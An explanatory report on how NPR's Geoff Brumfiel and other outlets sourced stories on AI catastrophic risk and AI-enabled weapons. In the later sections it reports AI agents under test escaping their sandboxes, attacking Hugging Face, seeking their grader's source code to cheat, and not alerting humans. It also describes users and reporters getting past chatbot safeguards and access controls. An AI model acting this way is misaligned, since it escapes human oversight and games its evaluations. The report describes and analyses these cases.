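# Experts and sources in Geoff Brumfiel's NPR coverage of AI catastrophic risk

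## Brumfiel's reporting and what is known of his sources

Geoff Brumfiel is a senior editor and correspondent on the science desk of NPR, the American public radio network. He edits stories on science and space and reports on the overlap between science and national security, including nuclear tests, missiles, satellites and, since at least 2023, artificial intelligence. On 15 September 2026, NPR's programme *All Things Considered* carried his story "What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat to humanity". This report does not assess that story's sources or balance because its text was not available. It draws instead on one earlier story about military AI, which can be read in full, and a larger number of stories that station listings describe in a line or two.

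Sourcing is a reporter's choice of whom to interview, quote and cite. It matters more than usual on this subject because there are no past cases against which a listener can check a forecast of human extinction. The listener has to judge the forecast largely by who is making it and what that person is in a position to know.

News stories often conflate catastrophic risk with existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, though studies set the threshold at different points. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. An engineered virus that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe by most definitions, but more than 99 percent of humanity would still be alive. The distinction matters for weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons)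 because an expert can believe that AI makes a biological attack more likely without believing that such an attack could cause human extinction.

### Career and beat

Brumfiel reported on physics and nuclear affairs before he covered AI. According to WITH Radio's profile, *Geoff Brumfiel*, he joined the journal *Nature* in 2002 as Washington correspondent, then worked in London from 2007 to 2013 as a senior reporter covering energy, space, climate and the physical sciences. His news reporting on the Fukushima nuclear accident won an award from the Association of British Science Writers in 2013. At NPR he reported on physics and space for three years, then edited coverage of basic research and climate science from April 2016 to September 2018. He has walked through villages left empty by the Fukushima accident and followed a shipment of highly enriched uranium out of Poland.

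Brumfiel has continued to cover nuclear weapons. Stations that broadcast NPR's programmes list his work online, including stories on Chinese missile fields, President Trump's wish to resume nuclear testing and what the film *A House of Dynamite* gets right about nuclear war. Two of the stories listed by WITH Radio rely on satellite images, one set of which NPR obtained exclusively. WNYC's *Geoff Brumfiel appears in the following* records that in February 2024 a single unnamed source confirmed to NPR that a new Russian weapon for attacking satellites was some kind of space-based nuclear system. Satellite images and unnamed sources are ordinary tools of national security reporting, where the people who know are often not free to talk, but they are less useful for a claim about what AI might do in ten years.

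### The AI stories

Most of Brumfiel's AI stories are not about weapons. In November 2023 he reported on face recognition for geese, and the following month he and a colleague, Regina Barber, reviewed the year in AI for NPR's science podcast *Short Wave*. The Seattle station KUOW lists other examples on its page *Geoff Brumfiel*. One story covered research in which amateur writers who used AI tools produced more creative stories, but the creativity of the group as a whole fell. Another covered a study in Poland of doctors who had grown used to an AI tool during colonoscopies. According to KUOW, they then appeared less likely to spot abnormalities without it. A third was about a company's AI-generated Bible content, which one of the site's creators compared to a "Marvel Universe of faith".

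From late 2025, Brumfiel's coverage was mostly about fake video. He covered the launch of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, in a story KUOW lists as "Kiss reality goodbye". In December, Brumfiel and Bond (2025) discussed how such videos shape what people take to be real in *2025 has seen an explosion of AI-generated slop*. In March 2026, WUNC (2026) ran his author note with a story on the possible end of the Sora app. By June he had turned to the politics of data centers. KVCR's *Stories by Geoff Brumfiel* includes his report that tech millionaires were blaming China, with little direct evidence, for local opposition to the centers.

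The titles suggest that Brumfiel is more occupied with what AI is doing to people now (their skills, their beliefs, their grip on what is real) than with what it might do to the species. These topics reveal little about his sourcing, and the summaries often mention "experts" but almost never name one. For example, *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Brumfiel and Jin, 2026) uses 1,431 words to explain how researchers at MIT think Russia's Burevestnik missile flies, but its summary has only 28. The summary credits the MIT group and quotes "one analyst", who calls the missile "almost certainly a terrible idea", but it doesn't identify the analyst or indicate whether anyone in the story disagreed.

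No other story by Brumfiel on AI and biological or nuclear weapons was found. That is weak evidence that he never wrote one, because the station pages that list his work leave out whole seasons of it. KVCR lists six stories from May to August 2026, WNYC covers November 2023 to April 2024, and the other stations list about ten stories each.

### A story with its sources on view

In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, Brumfiel (2023) wrote about the Gospel, a program that recommends targets to the Israeli military. Although the article concerns conventional war rather than weapons of mass destruction, it is the best available guide to how he handles a contested claim about a dangerous use of AI.

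Israel's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, developed the Gospel. Other AI programs first gather and classify intelligence. The Gospel then proposes a target, such as a fighter, a rocket launcher or a command post, and a human analyst decides whether to pass it on to soldiers in the field. Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza between the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and mid-December, but it was unclear how many the Gospel had proposed. Brumfiel quotes six people by name.

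| Person | Institution | Main claims | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy Suchman | Anthropologist, professor emeritus at Lancaster University | The devastation in Gaza does not fit the military's account of the system; sheer volume squeezes human review | First person quoted; returns in the section on critics |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Engineering director of AI assurance at Trail of Bits, a security firm | AI has high error rates; nobody can trace a bad decision to a responsible person or design choice | Opening; twice more in the section on critics |
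| Robert Ashley | Former head of the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency | AI lets commanders decide faster than their opponents; Russia and China are working on it too | Opening; final section |
| Anthony King | Professor of defense and security studies, University of Exeter | Shrinking armies want AI to search intelligence; autonomous weapons will follow | Explanatory section; closing words of the story |
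| Tal Mimran | Lecturer at Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting | The system is far faster than officers; analysts under pressure will tend to accept its advice | Explanatory section; section on critics |
| Blaise Misztal | Policy chief (vice president) of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America | Human analysts review what the system flags; its early training data had a gap | Explanatory section only |

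None of the six people on this list works for a company that builds large AI models, and Brumfiel doesn't present any of them as having built or operated the Gospel. The military did not respond directly to NPR's questions. Its side comes from posts on its website, mainly one of 2 November in which an unnamed spokesperson promised precise attacks and "minimal harm to those not involved". So nobody with access to the results answers the central factual question, whether the system picks targets accurately. Brumfiel also reports a harsher accusation, from +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, that Israel was using the system to manufacture targets so as to keep up the bombardment, but he says NPR had not independently verified it.

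The story quotes its two outright critics, Suchman and Khlaaf, first. Ashley follows with the military case, and he and King are the only sources in the last section, which describes a technology that will spread whatever its faults. The most useful sources fall between these two groups. One of them, Mimran, supplies the story's main number. He estimates that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its related systems can suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. Brumfiel reports this as at least 50 times faster, which is the low end of the range these figures allow; the high end is 120 times. Both ratios rest on one informed person's estimate. Mimran also warns that officers may find life easier if they "flow with the machine", which would matter a great deal if the machine were systematically wrong.

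Misztal's institute promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, and he stresses that the Gospel is not simply automatic. Yet his group's own report on an early trial, during the 2021 conflict in Gaza, found a flaw in how the system had learned. The military had kept many examples of what its analysts judged to be targets but discarded those they rejected. A program trained this way learns to recognize targets well but innocent objects badly. Misztal hoped the military had since fixed this but did not claim to know. This criticism is stronger evidence coming from a sympathetic source than from an opponent, and Brumfiel deserves credit for using it.

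For the extent of the damage in Gaza, Brumfiel cited two researchers outside the dispute. Corey Scher of the CUNY Graduate Center and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University had independently estimated that one in three buildings there was damaged or destroyed. Their figure cannot distinguish damage to targets a machine proposed from damage to targets people chose.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to the September 2026 story. The earlier piece is only one story, nearly three years older, about a system already in use, with effects a reporter can count, such as bombed buildings. The later story's headline was about warnings, which require a different kind of source.

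### The news of September 2026

A week before that story aired, on Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, quotes his accusation that both firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence and helps build its own successors. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story that ABC7 San Francisco published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

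Researchers had left AI companies with warnings like this before, but Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time people still at the company backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment in a superintelligent system, though he called the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

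Nolan cited Hubinger's figure alongside a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine learning researcher in the survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. The figures match less closely than they appear to, because Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question, as Nolan reports it, had no such deadline and included outcomes short of extinction.

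*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that this resignation drew so much attention because the events of 2026 had made people more receptive to warnings that had had little effect for years. The chronology fits this explanation. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered real computer systems during tests. Some security specialists were less alarmed. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

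On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. That harm would be very large but short of extinction, so Anthropic had publicly raised two quite different dangers within five days. Both involve loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Weapons of mass destruction hardly came up, and the separate debate about them has its own specialists.

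Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed Amodei. President Trump answered on Monday the 14th with a string of posts calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him by phone, during a podcast interview, that there was too much alarm. The same day, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments and companies to rein in AI, which posed "unprecedented risks", as quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Brumfiel's story went out the next day, Tuesday.

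## What specialists, AI companies and skeptics say about AI and weapons

Specialists in biological and nuclear weapons had been arguing about AI for years before the resignation at Anthropic. They mostly argue about whether AI makes a weapon easier to build or a nuclear war easier to start by mistake, which is a narrower question than extinction. No evidence connects any of the people below with Brumfiel's story. They are included to show whom a reporter on this subject could have interviewed and how much their answers would have differed.

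Much of the argument is about uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives a trained microbiologist no uplift. The same answer might save a beginner a week in the library, or be useless if the beginner can't act on it.

### Biological weapons: the alarm and the replies

An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, the chatbot gave him an attack plan that covered questions he had not thought to ask. The company then added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, so outsiders can't check how the product behaves now.

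Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, has given similar warnings for years. In 2023 he helped prepare a demonstration for a White House meeting, using accurate instructions he had obtained from ChatGPT. He has continued to probe the leading chatbots, sometimes posing as a crime writer. He has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He wants the industry to withhold a much wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users.

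Both men rely largely on transcripts. An expert can tell from a transcript whether the science is right and would help a colleague, but not whether someone outside the field could follow it in a laboratory. The companies focused on this second question in their replies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said that the chats the newspaper showed them did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. She added that the company accepts some unnecessary refusals on biology for the sake of caution. Google said that its biologists had judged Esvelt's chats harmless and the information in them public. It also said that its newest models would refuse some of the more serious requests other scientists had made.

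The companies are judging their own products here, and their leaders sound more worried when they talk about the future. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost all the AI leaders its reporters asked in private named a killer pathogen as their greatest fear, though the article calls this scenario plausible, not likely. The companies can consistently think that today's chats are harmless and that later ones may not be, and a reporter who quoted only one of these views would misstate their position.

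Skeptics say the information is already on the internet and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. Gustavo Palacios, a Mount Sinai virologist and former Defense Department laboratory scientist, compares a virus to a Swiss watch and doubts that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. The New York Times cites two studies that seem to conflict. In one, ChatGPT outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. In the other, which AI companies helped fund, chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but were not particularly helpful with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch.

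The results are compatible because the first study tested knowledge and the second tested laboratory work. The second is more relevant to amateurs, regardless of who funded it. But both studies predate the models now in use, and neither provides much evidence about professionals. Palacios himself is concerned about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the country's most secure laboratories, points out that experienced people may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus, and thinks some of the chats could help them refine a plan.

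*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines people who think the risk has already risen with people who only expect it to. The specialists saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less skilled people and states, the groups for whom Palacios thinks the barrier is strongest.

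### Anthropic's five cases

On Thursday 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases in which working scientists used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. The debate had lacked such evidence, and Anthropic knew of no other company that had made any public. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and organisms.

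Two of the cases concerned experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. One concerned how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two concerned toxins, which the researchers were studying largely for medical purposes. In every case, the users had bypassed controls that bar access from their countries.

Headlines about the cases used the word "blocked", which is only partly right. Anthropic banned the accounts, but its filters had stopped much less:

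- In the first virus case, a filter refused to help with a grant application. The operators of the platform that the researchers used then redirected refused questions to other companies' models, and they regained access to Claude within days of a ban.
- In the second, the filters confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical.
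- In the immune-evasion case, the far more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- The toxin research went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these were specialists working on new compounds.

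The cases show that skilled scientists in places Anthropic does not serve want its models and can get them, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it does not assert the scientists intended harm, and that it takes the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats". In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

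Outside experts drew very different conclusions from Anthropic's findings. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who reviewed them before publication, spoke to Volz of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In the same article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to weaponize the research. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious still. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that judging whether research belongs to a weapons program would require the scientists' publication records, their funding and other evidence about the country. Sneaking past access controls might indicate secrecy, or it might mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. Unless Weber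 saw more than Anthropic published, Koblentz's reading fits the evidence better.

Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programs for verified users. Weber also wants to limit access to trusted researchers. Restricting access may well be the right policy, but the argument for it depends on logs that only Anthropic can read. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for finding and publishing the cases. He complained that all of this was voluntary, since no US policy required developers to assess their models for such dangers.

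### Nuclear weapons

"AI and nuclear weapons" covers three questions, and an expert on one may know little about the others. The best known is about nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors and communications used to warn, order and restrain nuclear forces.

Herbert Lin, who studies security and emerging technology at Stanford, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody has seriously proposed letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. He calls the idea of handing the launch codes to ChatGPT a misleading caricature. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its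 formal decision procedures, but he considered it almost certain that AI would enter the systems around them.

Lin objects that the promises are too vague. An automated system could collect the warning data, interpret it and give the president a confident recommendation. The president would still decide, so there would be a human "in the loop", but the president would know only what the system had reported. People also tend to defer to computers, which is called automation bias. Lin therefore prefers the phrase "meaningful human control", because governments using it would at least have to work out what the human is there to do.

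Even a complete ban on AI in command and control would leave some dangers in place. Both men give the example of missile submarines, which deter attack because they can hide, survive a first strike and retaliate. If AI helped an enemy find them, each side would have more reason to strike first. Lin doubts that a treaty could prevent this, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to check what a computer program is for. He puts more faith in self-restraint, with governments using AI where mistakes do little harm and people have time to check the results, such as predicting which missile parts will soon fail.

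Shanahan's main concern is that AI could corrupt what leaders believe. An error in an intelligence program could spread through connected systems until it reached a leader who had no idea that AI was involved. An adversary could also fake a video of a president or general during a crisis. He fears that leaders will have false confidence in the information they see, with perhaps only minutes to question it.

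Lin illustrates the problem with a false alarm from November 1979, when a training tape ended up running on an operational US warning computer. A good training tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI system judging only by the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, and that it takes someone who can look beyond the data to recognize the mistake.

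Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The project grew out of a concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if the human's information is unreliable. One danger they describe is that an adversary could use commercial data to identify the people who run a nuclear force and deceive or blackmail them individually. They also list benefits, including more reliable warning of attack. They stress that the findings are a range of responses, not a consensus among the 32 experts.

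The evidence is thinnest on whether AI could help someone build a nuclear bomb. Shaw and colleagues list nuclear proliferation and terrorism among the risks, and their interviews cast doubt on the long-held belief that other countries can detect a secret weapons program. But they deliberately don't examine how much AI could help groups with little ability of their own. Shanahan says AI could be highly valuable for warhead design at minimal risk, but he is thinking of states that already have warheads. None of this supports a claim that a chatbot could give terrorists a nuclear weapon, which would also require enriched uranium or plutonium.

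### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert ratings of 24 dangers from AI, including weapons. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. Participants rated only the dangers they said they knew about, so each danger had between 34 and 163 raters. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

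A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

| Danger | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue (95% interval) | Chance with "pragmatic" safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |

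The second row includes cyberattacks, which could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so it is not the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. The two rows can't be added together because they overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", and only later gives the definition that includes financial cost.

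The high figures also depend on whom the team asked. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, although one tournament defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. The survey is more useful for comparing dangers than for predicting them. When all the participants chose their three greatest concerns, the category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose it.

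### Where the camps part

The hardest disagreement to settle is how much uplift AI provides, partly because real cases are ambiguous. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of preparing a toxin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator told The New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that he had asked for information anyone could find online. Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether he would have got as far without the chatbot.

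Evidence from conventional weapons suggests that people who already have skill and equipment gain the most from AI. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biology research, but it no longer gives that assurance about its current models.

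The camps disagree about how strong the physical barriers are but largely agree on policy. The clearest sign of that agreement is the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter of 4 June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Its signatories asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories that week. They included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Relman, Esvelt, Inglesby and Weber. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed.

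They could agree because the proposal makes sense on either view. If materials are the main obstacle, screening makes them harder to get; if AI is reducing the need for expertise, the remaining obstacles matter more. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. Some DNA manufacturers signed too, and many already screen orders voluntarily. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that a bill introduced in February by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening compulsory. But researchers have used AI to design variants of dangerous sequences that the screening software missed. They also suggested a fix.

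People disagree more about the safeguards inside AI models. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared them to "a flimsy wooden fence", and reporters at The New York Times bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards with a standard technique. Anthropic says its filters are robust in the areas they are meant to cover. Its own first case shows the limit of that defense, since the platform's operators sent the refused questions to more permissive models. Open models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to safeguard because no company can refuse the request or close the account. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens that he wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. Such reviews would not cover models developed elsewhere.

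## How other reporters chose and balanced their sources

Reporters covering AI and catastrophic risk could have called any of these specialists, company staff, campaigners, or other reporters, and their choices varied a great deal. For each story, it helps to know who speaks, who comes first and last, and whether anyone immediately answers a disputed claim.

Independent specialists here are people who study the subject and don't work for a company that builds AI. Campaigners are people whose job is to change policy or public opinion. Skeptics are defined by their opinions rather than their jobs, so the table below counts them separately. Yann LeCun, for instance, founded an AI company and thinks AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust to wipe out humanity.

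The table covers three news reports: Martin Kaste's September 2025 radio story for NPR, The New York Times' April 2026 investigation of chatbots and biological weapons, and Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from the week Jacob Coxon resigned.

| Story | Named sources | What they do | Skeptics among them | First and last to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaste | 6 | 1 economist, 2 campaigners, 1 app developer, 2 students | None, though one student has doubts | Jonathan Liu (developer); Nate Soares (campaigner) |
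| The New York Times | 9 | 7 specialists, 2 company staff | 1, Gustavo Palacios, and only about amateurs | David Relman; Brian Hie (both specialists) |
| Axios | 7 | 5 who run AI companies or had just left one, 2 outside researchers | 1, LeCun | Coxon; Geoffrey Hinton (outside researcher) |

### Inside NPR

In 2011 NPR profiled a small organization, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that was preparing for superhuman AI. Kaste went back to it fourteen years later. Its president, Soares, had spent about ten years trying to work out how to make AI go well, then given up and written a book with a colleague, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gives five of the fifteen recorded answers in the story, more than anyone else.

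Kaste quotes nobody from the companies that build large AI models. Liu had made an AI agent that swiped through a dating app for its user. He puts the chance of doom at around 50 percent and says he smiles about it "because there's nothing we can do about it". His attitude captures a mood in San Francisco, but he has no special knowledge of the danger. The one academic, the Smith College economist Jim Miller, explains that companies and countries race because each can reason that if it holds back, a rival will build the same thing slightly later. Miller is also a convinced doomer who has put off risky brain surgery, partly in the hope that a superhuman AI will spare humanity and offer him a safer treatment.

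Kaste's report develops the case for alarm more fully than the case against it. Soares tells him that the end could be a couple of years away, or a dozen. Kaste immediately summarizes the opposing views himself. Some critics, he reports, think current training methods can't produce even human-level intelligence. Others think the doomers are unintentionally advertising AI, and a writer in The Atlantic had called Soares and his co-author useful idiots. Kaste doesn't name any of these critics, and none of them speaks. The only recorded doubts about doom come from Natalia Trounce, a student in Berkeley's AI safety club, who doesn't think it's the most likely outcome.

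Better material was available, and NPR (2025) put some of it online but not in the broadcast. The story's reading list included the Atlantic rebuttal, work by the research nonprofit METR suggesting that AI might not yet be speeding up the development of smarter AI, and a piece on experts who doubted that human-level AI was near. NPR also made a longer podcast episode on the arguments for and against.

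Huo Jingnan had much more material for her NPR story, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), which appeared a year later, on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. The story quotes Coxon first. Soares appears again, along with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Huo could also draw on an investigation by researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI had brought in to examine how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

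OpenAI and these outsiders found that more than 1,000 agents had escaped the environments meant to isolate them. One agent led the attack on Hugging Face and about 700 followed. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. The outside researchers also found that the agents already had a way to cheat on their test, and that most of those involved in the attack were after the source code of the software that would grade them. This corrected OpenAI's first account, which was that the agents were trying to cheat.

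People who have read a company's records but don't work there are about the best sources a reporter can find on this subject, but they still depend on the company for access. Kokotajlo and others told NPR that a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems, was much more concerning than the one at Hugging Face, and OpenAI has given few details about it. Sources with access also offer their own judgments of what the evidence means. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, but another investigator could read the same transcripts and disagree.

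Huo writes that many AI researchers, though not all, share Coxon's concerns. The words "not all" link to one post on X, whose author Huo doesn't name in that sentence. Huo gives dissent about as little room as Kaste did. Anthropic and OpenAI had a chance to give their side, but neither responded to NPR.

In *Could AI kill us all?*, Rascoe (2026) chose a source outside the AI industry, Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton. On 13 September, she asked him about the fear that AI was getting fatally out of control. NPR's headline describes him as a "professor" responding to a former Anthropic employee, and the one-line summary omits his field and his answer. The former employee, Coxon, had appeared on *All Things Considered* three days earlier. A network can balance its coverage over a week by having a different guest each day, but only for people who listen all week.

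Geoff Brumfiel's story followed on the 15th, but it can't be placed in this comparison. His only story that can be compared with Kaste's is his 2023 report on the Gospel, the Israeli targeting program. Like Kaste, Brumfiel quoted six people, but the critics he quoted were named and had relevant expertise, and he put them first. The difference may be due as much to the subject as to the reporter, since the Gospel was already in use and its critics had something definite to criticize.

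### The New York Times and Axios

The Times investigation relies mainly on specialists, but not all of them are fully independent of the AI industry. Relman, whose account opens the article, and Kevin Esvelt, who supplied many of the transcripts, have both done work for AI companies. Such work lets outside scientists see what the companies' systems can do before release, but it can also limit what they may say afterwards.

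The reporters placed a response close to most claims. Esvelt's main examples involve chatbots from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company's response follows within a paragraph or two. The reporters also checked one of these responses. Google said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, and the next sentence cites a report that its latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions. The exception is Relman's story, the most frightening in the article, which no company answers because his confidentiality agreement keeps him from naming one.

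The Times also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, so readers didn't have to rely on the people who had produced them. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, called some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". The Times reported that most experts consider a major biological catastrophe unlikely, but that dozens said AI was one of several advances that had meaningfully raised the risk. Readers can't check who the dozens were, but they do learn that both views are widely held.

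Skeptics fare less well, because their main arguments first appear without a named source, and Palacios, who is named as making them, appears late. The last speaker is Hie, a Stanford biologist who uses AI to design proteins and viruses. He praises the technology's "tremendous upside" but concedes that it could be used to invent new toxins, which makes him a better choice for the ending than a pure enthusiast or a pure critic. The Times also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI denies the claims.

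The Axios explainer is much shorter and relies mostly on things people had said elsewhere. Of the seven, it describes only Sam Altman as speaking to Axios. It centers on a list of estimates of p(doom), insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes an extinction-scale disaster. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99 percent. Elon Musk has said around 20 percent, Dario Amodei 10 to 25 percent and Hinton 10 to 20 percent.

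Axios acknowledges that these numbers mean little. Some people use "doom" for literal extinction, others for the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, and Hinton calls all such estimates "just a wild guess". But the list is still the part a hurried reader will remember, and it gives Yampolskiy's near-certainty the same space as everyone else's figure. Axios names biological and chemical weapons among the main routes to catastrophe, yet none of its seven sources specializes in weapons. The closest it comes is a RAND report on keeping AI away from people who want to make them. The explainer also introduces its first source as "Anthropic's Jacob Coxon" without mentioning that he had resigned.

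### Two complaints about the coverage

Opinion writers don't have to present every side, so counting their sources in the same way would be unfair. Their complaints about news coverage are still worth testing.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) argues that the press and the industry are obsessed with rogue AI while a real military danger goes almost unnoticed. His example, from CNN, is an intelligence report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command produced with a large language model in the spring of 2026. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle quotes Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, mainly to illustrate what he considers the wrong fear.

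The incident is a good reason to interview people who know about military intelligence. It happened under human supervision, and it closely resembles what Jack Shanahan had warned about, a machine's error reaching people with the power to act on it. But Biddle writes that it could have led to human extinction, and he leaves the mechanism vague, as he accuses the AI researchers of doing. His scenario requires China to retaliate, the fighting to turn nuclear and the nuclear war to kill everyone.

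The danger a reporter chooses to cover largely determines which experts they consult. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary from June, starts with a New York Post headline about "bloodthirsty" AI models that were more willing than people to start a nuclear war. The headline was accurate, since language models in simulated crises run at King's College London turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. But the commentary argues that focusing on AI launching the weapons draws attention away from more likely dangers. A reporter following up on that headline would call the people who ran the simulation, though someone who understands warning systems might be more useful.

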